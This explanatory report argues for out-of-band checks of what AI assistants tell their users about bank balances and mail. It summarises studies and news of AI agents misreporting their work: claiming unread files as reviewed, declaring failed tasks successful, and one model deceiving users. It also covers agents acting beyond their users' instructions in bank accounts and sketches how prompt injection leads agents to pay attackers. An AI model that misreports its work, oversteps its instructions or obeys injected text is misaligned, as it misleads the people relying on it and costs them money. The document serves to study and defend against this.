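# Out-of-band verification for people whose information arrives through AI intermediaries

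## What is out-of-band verification, and who needs it when an AI handles their information?

Out-of-band verification means checking a claim through a channel that the party being checked cannot alter. For example, a bank customer who gets a call about a suspicious payment can hang up and ring the number on the back of their card. Similarly, an auditor can write to a company's bank for the balance instead of accepting the company's copy of the statement. The practice is old in banking, audit and computer security. People who rely on AI assistants to read their accounts and answer their mail now have a use for it too, because most of what they know about their own money and correspondence comes from the assistant.

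Suppose the owner of a small shop has handed her office work to an AI assistant. It logs in to the shop's bank account, reads and answers the mail, and writes a one-page report every Friday. One Friday it reports a balance of $18,400, lists the $6,200 invoice from the shop's main supplier as paid, and says that no messages need her attention. She has not opened the bank's website or the inbox for a month, because she got the assistant so that she wouldn't have to. Her balances, messages and reports therefore all reach her through one system, and if it gets something wrong, nothing else she reads will reveal the error.

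The shop owner is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an assistant acts and to whom it reports. The assistant is an *AI intermediary*, an AI system that stands between the principal and the sources of information, which here are the bank, the correspondents and the shop's records. A *channel* is the whole route a fact takes from its source to the principal, including every system that carries, summarises or displays it. For example, in the service that launched with OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), users link their accounts through Plaid, a company that passes account data from banks to apps. A balance travels from the bank to Plaid, then to ChatGPT, then to the screen, and an error at any of these points changes what the user reads.

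An *out-of-band check* gets its answer by a route that the party being checked cannot alter, while an *in-band check* gets its answer through the channel being checked. If an AI assistant tells someone her bank balance, asking it to look again is an in-band check. She can check out-of-band by opening the bank's own app on a phone the assistant has no access to, reading a paper statement, or visiting the branch. An email from the bank is not out-of-band if the assistant runs her inbox.

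### Where the term comes from

The term "out-of-band" comes from telephone engineering, where a band is a range of frequencies and an out-of-band signal travels outside the band that carries voices, or on a separate link. In the mid-twentieth century, American long-distance exchanges controlled calls with tones in the same band as the voices, and a tone of 2,600 hertz meant that a line was idle. In the 1960s, hobbyists found that they could play this tone into a handset, take control of the line and make free calls, because the exchange could not distinguish a caller's tone from the network's own. The telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to separate links that callers could not reach.

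Computer security adopted the term "out-of-band" for logins. TechTarget's *out-of-band authentication* defines the practice as a kind of two-factor login that requires the usual name and password plus a second check through a separate communication channel. Financial institutions often use it.

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, defines an out-of-band authenticator more precisely as "a physical device that is uniquely addressable" and can communicate securely with the verifier (the party that checks the login) "over an independent communications channel". NIST calls this the secondary channel. The person logging in must possess and control the device. Typically the verifier sends a random code of at least six digits to a phone, and the person types it into the login page. The code works once and expires within ten minutes. Alternatively,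 the login page shows the code, and the person enters or scans it on the phone.

The previous edition, which OpenID Foundation Japan keeps a copy of, used "distinct" where the current one uses "independent". "Independent" is the better word for the shop because text messages and email, though distinct routes, are hardly independent if one assistant reads both.

NIST allows both channels to end on the same device, provided that the device does not leak information from one to the other without the person taking part. An assistant with access to everything on a phone could cause such a leak. Akoya (2026), a company that sells banks an alternative to password sharing, warns that an agent able to read a customer's email or texts may complete the bank's second check by itself. Akoya has a commercial interest in this warning, but the mechanism is plausible. NIST also rules out email as the second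 channel, because a password alone may open it and because attackers can intercept or reroute it.

The current edition also drops a method in which the user compared two codes and pressed "approve". People approved without comparing the codes, and some attackers sent repeated requests until a tired user accepted one, so NIST now requires the user to transfer the code from one channel to the other.

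### Who is acting, and what is true

Authentication confirms who is acting, but it doesn't show whether what the shop owner reads is true, which is what she needs to know.

Suppose the bank sends a code to her phone whenever the assistant logs in, and she types it in each time. Her entering the code gives the bank fair grounds to think she approved the session, but it doesn't help her check the $18,400. An assistant with full permission can still misread a figure, and a thief with a stolen password could read it correctly.

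Panellists in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* pointed out that banks built their fraud and identity defences for humans and did not plan for AI agents using a customer's own credentials. Even if banks fixed this, the owner would still have only the assistant's word for her balance. Her check needs a separate route, as out-of-band authentication does, but she is now the one verifying. She wants the bank's record to reach her without passing through the assistant.

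### Four ways to be misled

The Friday report could be wrong because of an honest mistake. For example, the assistant could have access to the account's current balance of $12,200 but report $18,400, the balance before the supplier's payment went out.

A report can also have gaps that the assistant doesn't disclose. The connection to the bank might fail on Wednesday night, and the assistant might use the last figure it has without saying so. It might also read only sixty of the week's ninety messages before concluding that none needed attention. Every line of the report may be accurate about what the assistant saw, but the owner has no reason to suspect that thirty messages are missing.

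An outsider can also deceive the assistant, for example by writing in the supplier's name with new bank details. The assistant then pays the invoice into that account and reports it as paid. A more technical version is *prompt injection*, in which attackers manipulate an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks* listed it among the risks OpenAI was trying to guard against when it launched an agent that could act on the web. Prompt injection works like the telephone hobbyists' trick. The assistant receives its instructions and the material it reads as text in one stream, so whoever controls that material can imitate the instructions. The security firm Zscaler got four of 26 AI models to make payments this way in controlled tests, according to Callsign's *Agentic banking has already arrived and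 your fraud stack can't see it*. Callsign sells fraud protection and is reporting the figure second-hand, so it is better evidence that the attack can work than of how often it does.

The last possibility is that the assistant deliberately deceives the user by reporting something its own information contradicts. For example, it reports an invoice as paid when it never paid it and its own log shows no payment. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), which summarises a report by the newsletter Platformer. How often other assistants misreport their work has to be measured, and the next section covers this.

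These four causes overlap. If the assistant notices a gap and deliberately doesn't mention it, that is already deception. More important for the owner, all four can produce the same page with the same $18,400 on it. She can't diagnose the cause before choosing a remedy, so she needs a check that works for all of them.

### Why "are you sure?" is an in-band check

If the figure looks high to her and she asks the assistant whether it is sure, the answer comes from the same assistant, using the same bank connection and mail.

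The question can help after an honest slip, because the assistant may look again and correct itself. If there is a gap in its information, it may confirm the figure in good faith, because $18,400 is the last balance it retrieved. Asking when it last reached the bank would be better, but she would have to suspect a gap to think of it. If the supplier's email was forged, the assistant can reread it and find the same new bank details. An attacker who has hidden instructions in the mail can include one for answering follow-up questions. An assistant that reported a payment it never made can report it again. Asking for a screenshot of the account doesn't solve the problem, because the assistant supplies that too.

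A little probability makes the difference plain. A check is worth something to the extent that it comes out differently when the claim is true and when it is false. Say that 5% of the assistant's balances are wrong, that it answers "yes, I'm sure" 98% of the time when the balance is right, and that it gives the same answer 90% of the time when the balance is wrong. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) After hearing "yes", the chance that the balance is wrong is

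(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.98) ≈ 0.046

or 4.6%. The owner started at 5%, so she has gained almost nothing.

Now let her open the bank's app instead. Say it shows a matching figure 99.5% of the time when the assistant's balance is right, the remainder being payments that post between the two readings, and 1% of the time when it is wrong. If the figures match, the same sum gives

(0.05 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.995) ≈ 0.0005

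or about one chance in 1,900. The app need not be especially accurate for this. What counts is that its figure does not depend on the assistant's mistake. If she read the app through the assistant, the 1% would climb back towards 90% and most of the gain would go.

### Do people really live like this?

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article of 22 October, that major US banks were detecting unauthorised AI agents inside customer accounts. Usually the customer had given the agent permission and a login, which most banks' guidelines forbid. Some banks had also tracked agents that contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Mills said a day later, in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that many cases involved customers "giving their username or password to an AI agent" that the bank had not vetted.

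CBS News was following up the Axios story, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence. The sources are mostly unnamed, and the reporting doesn't say how many accounts were involved or how much money was lost. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said that the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. The claim that agents exceeded their instructions is also the hardest for a bank to establish. Mills reported that many banks cannot tell whether an agent's activity is user-directed. A bank can see the agent's actions but not the customer's instructions. A customer who relies on the agent for news of her account doesn't see its actions, so she has to compare her instructions with the bank's own record to tell whether the agent exceeded them.

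The worry extends beyond bankers. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz said agents that read email and pay bills could be "taken advantage of" or "decide to go beyond the scope of what ...".

Several banks have begun to restrict outside agents, and most already allow or are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent read an account without acting in it. OpenAI says ChatGPT's finance feature can likewise read balances and transactions but cannot change anything in the accounts. Read-only access protects the money from the agent, but it doesn't make the Friday report more accurate, because an assistant that can only read an account can still misstate what is in it.

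The other parts of the shop owner's arrangement are also on sale. OpenAI's Dots are assistants that take on continuing duties. Newsroom America reports that a journalist's test Dot drafted an email to a lawyer and answered a bookkeeper's questions. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2 December 2026), OpenAI announced that it was extending Dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, and gave examples such as catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill. Another OpenAI product can check dashboards each morning and send a summary of what changed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*.

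There does not seem to be a reliable figure for how many people have handed their mail or money over to an AI. The nearest is a survey of 2,026 US adults by SEON, a fraud-prevention company. In *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*, Bacudo (2026) reports that 68% of respondents use an AI agent at least weekly for a personal task, while 50% would be uncomfortable letting one use their card details for a purchase they had asked for. A personal task could be a dinner reservation, so the 68% does not show how many people have given an AI access to their accounts. It also looks high beside Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults in which about a quarter used chatbots daily, though that figure is for daily rather than weekly use and the surveys were months apart. OpenAI says more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT questions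 about money. Most of them may still look at their own bank statements, which is already an out-of-band check.

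## How often do AI assistants misreport what they did or what they read?

The 5% error rate in the shop owner's calculation was invented, and no study seems to have measured the real rate for bank balances. Researchers have mostly measured how AI agents report on their own work, in programming and in simulated customer service. Many of the rates they found are high, but it matters what each one is a percentage of. For example, an agent that hides half of its failures but rarely fails still gives mostly true reports.

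Two kinds of misreport recur in this research. *Overclaiming* is reporting work that the agent's own record shows it did not do, such as claiming to have read a file it never opened. *False success* is claiming that a task is done when the state of the system shows that it is not. An agent can do one without the other. Suppose the shop's assistant submits a payment, the bank rejects it without notice, and the assistant reports the invoice as paid. This is a false success but not overclaiming, because everything in the assistant's record indicates that the payment went through.

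### Reviews that skip files

One of the faulty Friday reports came from an assistant that had read sixty of the week's ninety messages and didn't mention the rest. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested for almost the same failure. In its test, OverclaimBench, an agent is given a folder of files and asked to review all of them. There are five scenarios: turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing the configuration of cloud infrastructure, and deciding whether a payments service is ready to ship.

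The researchers made every folder small enough for each model to take in at once, so no agent had to skip anything for lack of room. They didn't break any tools or pressure the agents to hide anything. In the prompt, they asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

The study covered twelve models. Eight were commercial models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok families, each running in its developer's own software, and four were open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model attempted each of the five scenarios twenty times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of them on security grounds, leaving 1,140 runs.

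To measure coverage, Smyth and colleagues kept a transcript of every command an agent ran and all the output it received. They counted a file as touched if that output included at least one line from the file that appears nowhere else in the folder. This measure doesn't depend on the agent's own account of what it did, but it is lenient, because a single search hit can be enough to count a long file as touched.

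Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. An AI judge compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of untouched files, and sorted these incomplete runs into three groups. In an *admission*, the agent said it had not covered everything. In an *omission*, it neither said this nor claimed full coverage. In an *explicit overclaim*, it claimed to have reviewed everything. For the shop owner, "I read sixty of the ninety messages" would be an admission, "nothing needs your attention" would be an omission, and "I read all ninety and nothing needs your attention" would be an explicit overclaim.

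| Outcome | Runs (of 1,140) | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Admission | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Omission | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Explicit overclaim | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

Smyth and colleagues call omissions and explicit overclaims *misleading*. Together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, or 54.6% of all runs. A claim of full coverage was false in 409 runs and could have been true in at most 366, so in this test such claims were false more often than true.

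The models misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5 explicitly overclaimed in 59% of its incomplete runs but never simply left a gap unmentioned. Grok-4.6 overclaimed in only 10% and left the gap unmentioned in 66%. The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. More capable models in the Claude and GPT families were no better at disclosing the gaps they left.

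The last column of the table comes from defects the researchers planted in the files, between one and four per scenario. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file, because an agent reported a defect 83.2% of the time when it had read the relevant lines and 1.8% of the time when it hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, partly because many admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. But because these agents admitted the gap, anyone reading their reports knew there was more to check.

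In 1,200 further runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade the use of subagents, which are helpers that take over part of a task. Requiring subagents raised coverage, but depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that still had gaps did not disclose them.

These percentages should not be applied to the Friday report. They come from only five scenarios, which the researchers made demanding, with large nested folders, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. An inbox of ninety short messages might be easier, but it is still a set of documents that must all be read, and the gaps appeared in that kind of work.

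### Tasks reported as done

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes a case in which an airline's AI agent told a customer that it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database had no record of it. Advani looked for such false reports of success in records of other people's tests. The larger set, of 9,876 runs, came from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database is in the right state.

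The agents failed in 1,730 runs. Advani sorted these by searching the closing messages for phrases that claimed success, such as "successfully" and "all set", or admitted failure, such as "unable". People who read 200 of the messages agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of cases. By this measure, the agents claimed success in 45% of the airline failures and 48% of the retail failures.

Those are shares of failures, and the agents completed most of their tasks. Of all 5,826 airline and retail conversations, 601 (about 10%) ended in false success. If all the successful runs also ended with a claim of success, about 12% of the "done" messages were false. This is the closest figure in the literature to the shop owner's invented 5%, although it covers actions, not balances, and a benchmark isn't a random sample of customer requests.

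Advani's second set has a much higher figure, 75.8%. It comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in email, calendar, payment, music and shopping apps. The agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" into a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Advani kept only failed runs in which the agent had written one or the other, and only from two agent designs that sometimes wrote "fail". In 1,425 of those 1,879 runs, the agent had written "success". The 75.8% therefore measures how often these agents reported a failure as a success, not how often they failed. The models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also old.

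False successes made up only 3% of failures in the telecoms tasks, which is the most interesting result for out-of-band verification. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can act on the records, but the telecoms customer has the faulty phone and can check it independently. If the agent says that mobile data is working again, the customer can look at the phone and object, and presumably the conversation continues until the agent fixes the fault or gives up. The low rate is what one would expect if being able to check the facts independently reduces false claims.

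This is weak evidence for that, however, because there was only one such domain, with 15 false successes among 442 failures. Advani presents the explanation as a hypothesis. The telecoms tasks also differ in other ways. An agent troubleshooting a phone has less reason to write "your refund has been processed", the sort of phrase the search looked for. Separating the causes would require running the same tasks twice, once with a customer who can see the state of the system and once with a customer who can't.

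### Why AI judges missed the false claims

A company with thousands of such conversations might have another AI read them and flag the suspicious ones. Advani tested this with five models, five wordings of the request, and a sample of 295 tau2-bench conversations.

The usual yardstick for such a judge is *AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The judge gives every conversation a score for how likely it is to be a false success. Now pick one false success and one real success at random. AUROC is the probability that the false one has the higher score, with ties counting as half:

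AUROC = P(score of false > score of real) + ½ P(scores equal)

A perfect judge gets 1 and a coin toss gets 0.5. A judge below 0.5 tends to rank the pair the wrong way round.

The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached only 0.64, and only when Advani hid the agent's closing message from it. Giving it the full task specification, which even the agent had not had, made no real difference. In practice this is close to useless. A company that used the best judge to pick out the most suspicious 10% of conversations would catch 13% of the false successes, compared with 10% if it picked conversations at random.

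The judges rated conversations with confident phrases like "has been processed" as more complete than conversations with admissions of failure, whatever had happened. When they had to tell false successes from honest failures, their AUROC fell to between 0.18 and 0.30. The agent had failed in both kinds of conversation, but the judges mostly flagged the ones where it admitted failing. On AppWorld, which has no closing messages, they seemed to treat a long series of actions as a sign of success, and their best AUROC was 0.54, even with a reminder that merely reading data cannot place an order.

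Advani trained a simple statistical classifier on labelled examples, and it did much better. When it flagged 10% of the tau2-bench conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half its flags were false alarms. But it also depends on surface patterns. In a small test, rewriting honest failures in a confident style fooled both the classifier and the judges in roughly 20 to 25% of cases.

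### Reports from real work

Benchmarks do not establish how agents behave when real people depend on them. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between software developers and their coding agents. They took one work report from each session that had one, which gave them 435 reports. In 162 of these (37.24%), they found at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support. Fifty-seven reports had three or more such claims.

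Yang and colleagues use a broader standard than the two above. A claim counts against the report if it goes beyond what the records establish, even if it later turns out to be true. The developers also aren't typical users, since they worked on public projects and had opted into logging. Sessions that they abandoned may have left no log. Yang and colleagues therefore present the 37% as a description of their sample, not an estimate for coding agents in general.

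They also studied what these claims look like, using a separate set of 339 disputed claims in which a user had objected and the agent had then conceded the point. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. This set can't show how often such claims occur, because it leaves out every error that nobody noticed.

In one case, a developer had an agent working on a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes waiting for a project to accept them. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The developer then saw that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent had uploaded its work to the project's main repository, but the pull request followed a contributor's separate copy. The merge, the tests and the upload had all happened, so the agent could have convincingly cited any of them if asked "are you sure?", but the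 mistake was visible on the pull request itself.

Another agent told its user that the list of pending to-do items had gone from 6 to 14. The agent had created four new items, so the total was 10. It recounted when the user asked why the number had jumped. This is the closest case in the collection to a false bank balance. A third agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check was for the version before the fix. The shop's assistant made the same kind of mistake when it quoted a balance from before the supplier's payment.

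Sorting out a disputed claim took a median of three further messages from the user, and the average was 4.3.

Yang and colleagues also built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's record. It runs on GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model than Advani's judges. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found 60% when given only a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with Advani, but the results suggest that a recent AI judge can do well if it checks claims against records.

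Such a judge still needs an accurate record to work from. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, which found clear signs of forged tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 agent transcripts (a later section covers this kind of manipulation). A second model may also share the first one's mistakes, as the next section discusses.

### What users complain about

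*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examined 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. It used an AI classifier to help find 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way its user had not expected. In 10.3% of these, the agent gave a false account of its own actions. In one case, an agent reported that it had updated all fifteen files, but the user discovered that it had not updated one of them.

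That 10.3% is a share of complaints, so it can't be turned into a share of tasks. People post about what annoys them, and the communities lean heavily towards programming. Users also can't post about misreports they never discover, so the count leaves those out.

Mittal and colleagues checked how well the Reddit posts reflect experience by showing 73 frequent users of agents written examples of failures and asking whether each type had ever happened to them. Between 14 and 17 users saw each type. The types that were common on Reddit were no more likely than other types to be common among these users. Memory was also a poor guide, since only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific failure before seeing the examples.

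The types of failure that the participants rated most serious tended to be the ones they expected to be hardest to notice, and false accounts of actions were among these. These ratings are opinions about short written scenarios, and most of the participants work in software and research. Still, they give the shop owner a reason not to treat a month without visible problems as evidence that there were none.

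### When the agent is fooled first

Sometimes the agent repeats a falsehood it got from elsewhere. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) set up seven websites and gave browser agents 519 tasks on them. Each task ran once on the normal site and once with a fault they had inserted. In one family of faults, the site returns a success message but saves nothing.

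In a typical run, an agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on a shopping site, received a forged success response and declared the task finished at its fifth step. It didn't check the order's status, which would have shown no return. It had completed the same task on the normal site. The six agents that read web pages as text failed in 70% of their 504 runs with this kind of fault.

Across all the faults, between 54% and 85% of the runs that these agents declared finished had failed, depending on the model. Because the researchers put a fault into every one of those runs, the figures show what agents do once something has gone wrong, not how often they go wrong on ordinary websites. Yin and colleagues made sure that a competent user could detect and work around each fault, but the agents often stopped without checking. People's success rate on a first attempt also fell when there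 was a fault, from 76.4% to 66.4% on a sample of 140 tasks. The six agents lost between 18 and 28 percentage points on the full set.

No check that relies on the agent's record can catch this kind of failure, because the record contains a success response that matches the report. Only the shopping site's own list of orders shows that the return does not exist.

### News and messages

An assistant that summarises mail is relaying other people's words, and it makes a different kind of error when it does this. Most of the evidence is about news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers that AI assistants had given to questions about current affairs. The answers covered 18 countries and 14 languages.

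The EBU (2025) found at least one significant issue in 45% of the AI assistant answers it studied. That figure includes poor sourcing, which affected 31%, so it overstates how often the assistants got facts wrong. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, appeared in 20% of the answers. Google's Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers.

The assistants had been improving: when the EBU and BBC compared the BBC's own results with those of an earlier study, the share of answers with a significant issue had fallen from 51% to 37%. The newer study still seems to be the latest edition, since the EBU was citing it a year later in its call for rules on AI and news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The assistants it tested are therefore well out of date.

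A newer test looks more favourable. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes how the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. But a chatbot that is good at recognising well-known propaganda could still be bad at summarising an article faithfully.

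Neither test involved private messages. The best-known case that comes close is Apple's notification summaries, a feature that condenses several alerts from an app into a line or two on an iPhone's lock screen. In December 2024 it produced a summary under the BBC's name saying that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of a US health insurer, had shot himself. He had not, and the BBC had never reported it. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news apps. A single incident doesn't show how often such errors occur, but this one is relevant because the error appeared under the name of a trusted sender. A reader had to open the BBC's app to find out that the BBC hadn't written it. Similarly, a shop owner who gets her supplier's emails as one-line summaries would have to open the emails to check what the supplier wrote.

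### Misreporting without an intent to deceive

Few of these misreports require an intent to deceive. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming without reference to intent, and they suggest that training causes it. Developers train agents by rewarding results that a grader approves of. If the grader sees only the final report, a confident claim of completion earns the reward whether or not the agent did the work, and admitting a gap may earn less. This does little harm on easy tasks, because the agent does the work anyway. On long, tedious tasks, doing the work takes much more effort than claiming to have done it.

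They did not test this explanation, but it has some support. They note that OpenAI blamed such grading for false claims by an earlier model, o3, about its own actions. OpenAI reported reducing the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench.

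More reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, had the highest rate of false success among the models in Advani's tau2-bench data, claiming success in 79% of its failures. In those runs, it typically reasoned about why the action should have worked, then said it had worked without checking the database. Asking such an agent to explain itself would probably produce more of the same reasoning, so the shop owner would still have to look at the account.

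## What makes a second channel independent, and does a second AI count?

Looking at the account helps the shop owner only if the assistant can't affect what she sees there, and that can be hard to judge. Even a text message from the bank may not be independent, because the assistant may be able to delete it. If the assistant supplied the link, a page that looks like the bank's website may be fake.

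Auditors have a similar problem, because much of their evidence comes from the company they are checking. In the United States, they follow *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard from the PCAOB, which oversees audits of public companies. It generally ranks evidence from a knowledgeable outsider above evidence from inside the company, evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly, and originals above copies. Auditors may question the company's staff, but the answers are not sufficient evidence by themselves, for much the same reason that asking "are you sure?" doesn't confirm the owner's balance.

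### Five questions to ask about a channel

The owner can judge how independent a channel is by asking:

1. Does the fact come from another source? The bank keeps its own record of her balance. The assistant's logs, screenshots and earlier reports all come from the assistant.
2. Does the fact travel by another path? If the assistant downloads a bank statement and saves it for her, the source is the bank but the path runs through the assistant. Auditors often receive outside documents this way. PCAOB requires them to find out how the company received and handled such a document, and to test either the document itself for changes or the company's controls over it.
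3. Who chose the address or phone number? A call to "the bank" on a number the assistant found reaches whoever owns that number.
4. Who controls the display? An assistant that can operate her phone can also dismiss or cover what is on the screen. European payment rules deal with a related risk. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* requires payment companies to ensure that a breach of one part of a login doesn't compromise the others, and to take extra precautions when a part runs on a multi-purpose device, such as a phone.
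5. Can the assistant change the settings or find out about the check? If it can log in to the bank, it may be able to change the number that receives alerts. Under NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the identity guidelines described earlier, changing a registered phone number counts as adding a new authenticator, with the same safeguards. Finding out matters because, as PCAOB warns auditors, people may do a job differently when someone is watching. A check that the assistant can see coming only tests how it behaves when it expects one.

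A channel fails one of these questions if the assistant could alter the answer, even by accident. The owner doesn't have to suspect the assistant of dishonesty.

### Six candidates for the shop

Suppose the assistant has the owner's full bank login and can read her text messages through a synced computer, but cannot operate her phone. The table applies the five questions to six ways she might check the $18,400.

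| Candidate | Other source? | Other path? | Address chosen without the assistant? | Display out of its reach? | Settings and timing out of its reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank text message that the assistant also reads | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it has changed the number | Only if it can't delete messages | No |
| Bank's app, opened by the owner on her phone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
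| Link supplied by the assistant | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown | No |
| Statement saved by the assistant | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Paper statement sent to the shop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not if it can switch off paper |
| Second AI that reads the Friday report | No | No | No | Depends on the setup | Depends on the setup |

An assistant that can read the bank's text messages poses a different problem from one that can alter them. A login code stops protecting the account once the assistant can read it, but a balance doesn't have to be secret from the assistant. If the assistant can read the bank's message but can't delete, hide or imitate it, the balance on the owner's phone is still good evidence. The larger weakness is that alerts can stop without the owner noticing. If the assistant turned them off, or the bank had an old number, she would see no messages, just as in a quiet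 week.

The bank's app is the best of the six for a quick balance check, as long as the assistant can't operate the phone. But it is independent only for facts the bank knows. It can show that $6,200 left the account and where it went, but it may not show whether the receiving account belongs to the supplier. The PCAOB treats this as a separate requirement, *relevance*, which means that the evidence must bear on the claim being tested.

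A link from the assistant is the weakest of the channels that seem to lead to the bank, because even an honest assistant could have copied it from a forged email. The owner can avoid this by typing the address printed on her bank card. The saved statement has a similar flaw, and its official appearance doesn't help much, since forged bank confirmations have fooled professional auditors (see the next section). Paper sent by the bank avoids both problems, but it typically comes once a month, and someone with the bank login can often switch the account to paperless.

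### How often two checks fail together

These questions matter because a second check is only useful when it doesn't fail along with the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call the bad outcome *false agreement*, which is the event in which two checkers both accept the same false claim. The assistant can count as one of the checkers, because it has in effect accepted every claim in its report. The rate of false agreement is

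FA = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁))·√(p₂(1−p₂))

where

- FA is the share of false claims that both checkers accept,
- p₁ is the share of false claims that the first checker accepts,
- p₂ is the share of false claims that the second checker accepts, and
- ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if one checker's errors reveal nothing about the other's, and positive if they tend to accept the same false claims.

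The formula rearranges the definition of correlation. Each checker scores 1 when it accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects one. The product p₁·p₂ is how often both would score 1 if their errors were independent. The remaining term is the covariance of the two scores, which equals their correlation times their two standard deviations. Each standard deviation is √(p(1−p)).

Say the assistant accepts 10% of false claims and the second checker accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of false claims. If ρ is 0.3, the rate is

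0.005 + 0.3 × 0.300 × 0.218 ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5%. At worst it is 5%, because the two can't jointly accept more false claims than the better one accepts alone. (This happens at a ρ of about 0.69. With different error rates, the correlation can't reach 1.)

In terms of 1,000 false claims, of which the assistant accepts 100:

| Correlation of errors | False claims that both accept | Assistant's errors that the second checker catches |
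|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 95 |
| 0.3 | 25 | 75 |
| About 0.69 (worst case) | 50 | 50 |

The second checker is equally accurate in all three rows. All that changes is whether it errs on the same claims as the assistant.

### Why a common cause matters more than the number of checks

More overlap means more missed errors. Adding checkers to make up for this works poorly when the errors have a common cause, such as a forged email that every checker reads.

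Suppose, using invented numbers, that each checker accepts 5% of false claims. One percentage point of that comes from forged documents that fool every checker at once, and the rest is independent. Two checkers together let through about 1.2% of false claims, three let through 1.01%, and ten let through 1.00%. If all their errors were independent, two would let through 0.25% and three about 0.01%. After the second checker, the owner gains almost nothing by adding more, but she could remove most of the remaining errors with one check that doesn't rely on the forged document, such as a call to the supplier. The PCAOB similarly tells auditors that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for the poor quality of that evidence.

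AI models show this pattern strongly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The number of effectively independent votes in a panel of k judges is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

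where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, although independent judges would be expected to do this on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel, and in two repeats with other sentence collections it did better.

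Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. Questions about a bank balance are less ambiguous, and models probably make fewer errors on them. But wherever the models' errors overlap, a panel still provides less independent checking than its size suggests.

### The case for a second AI

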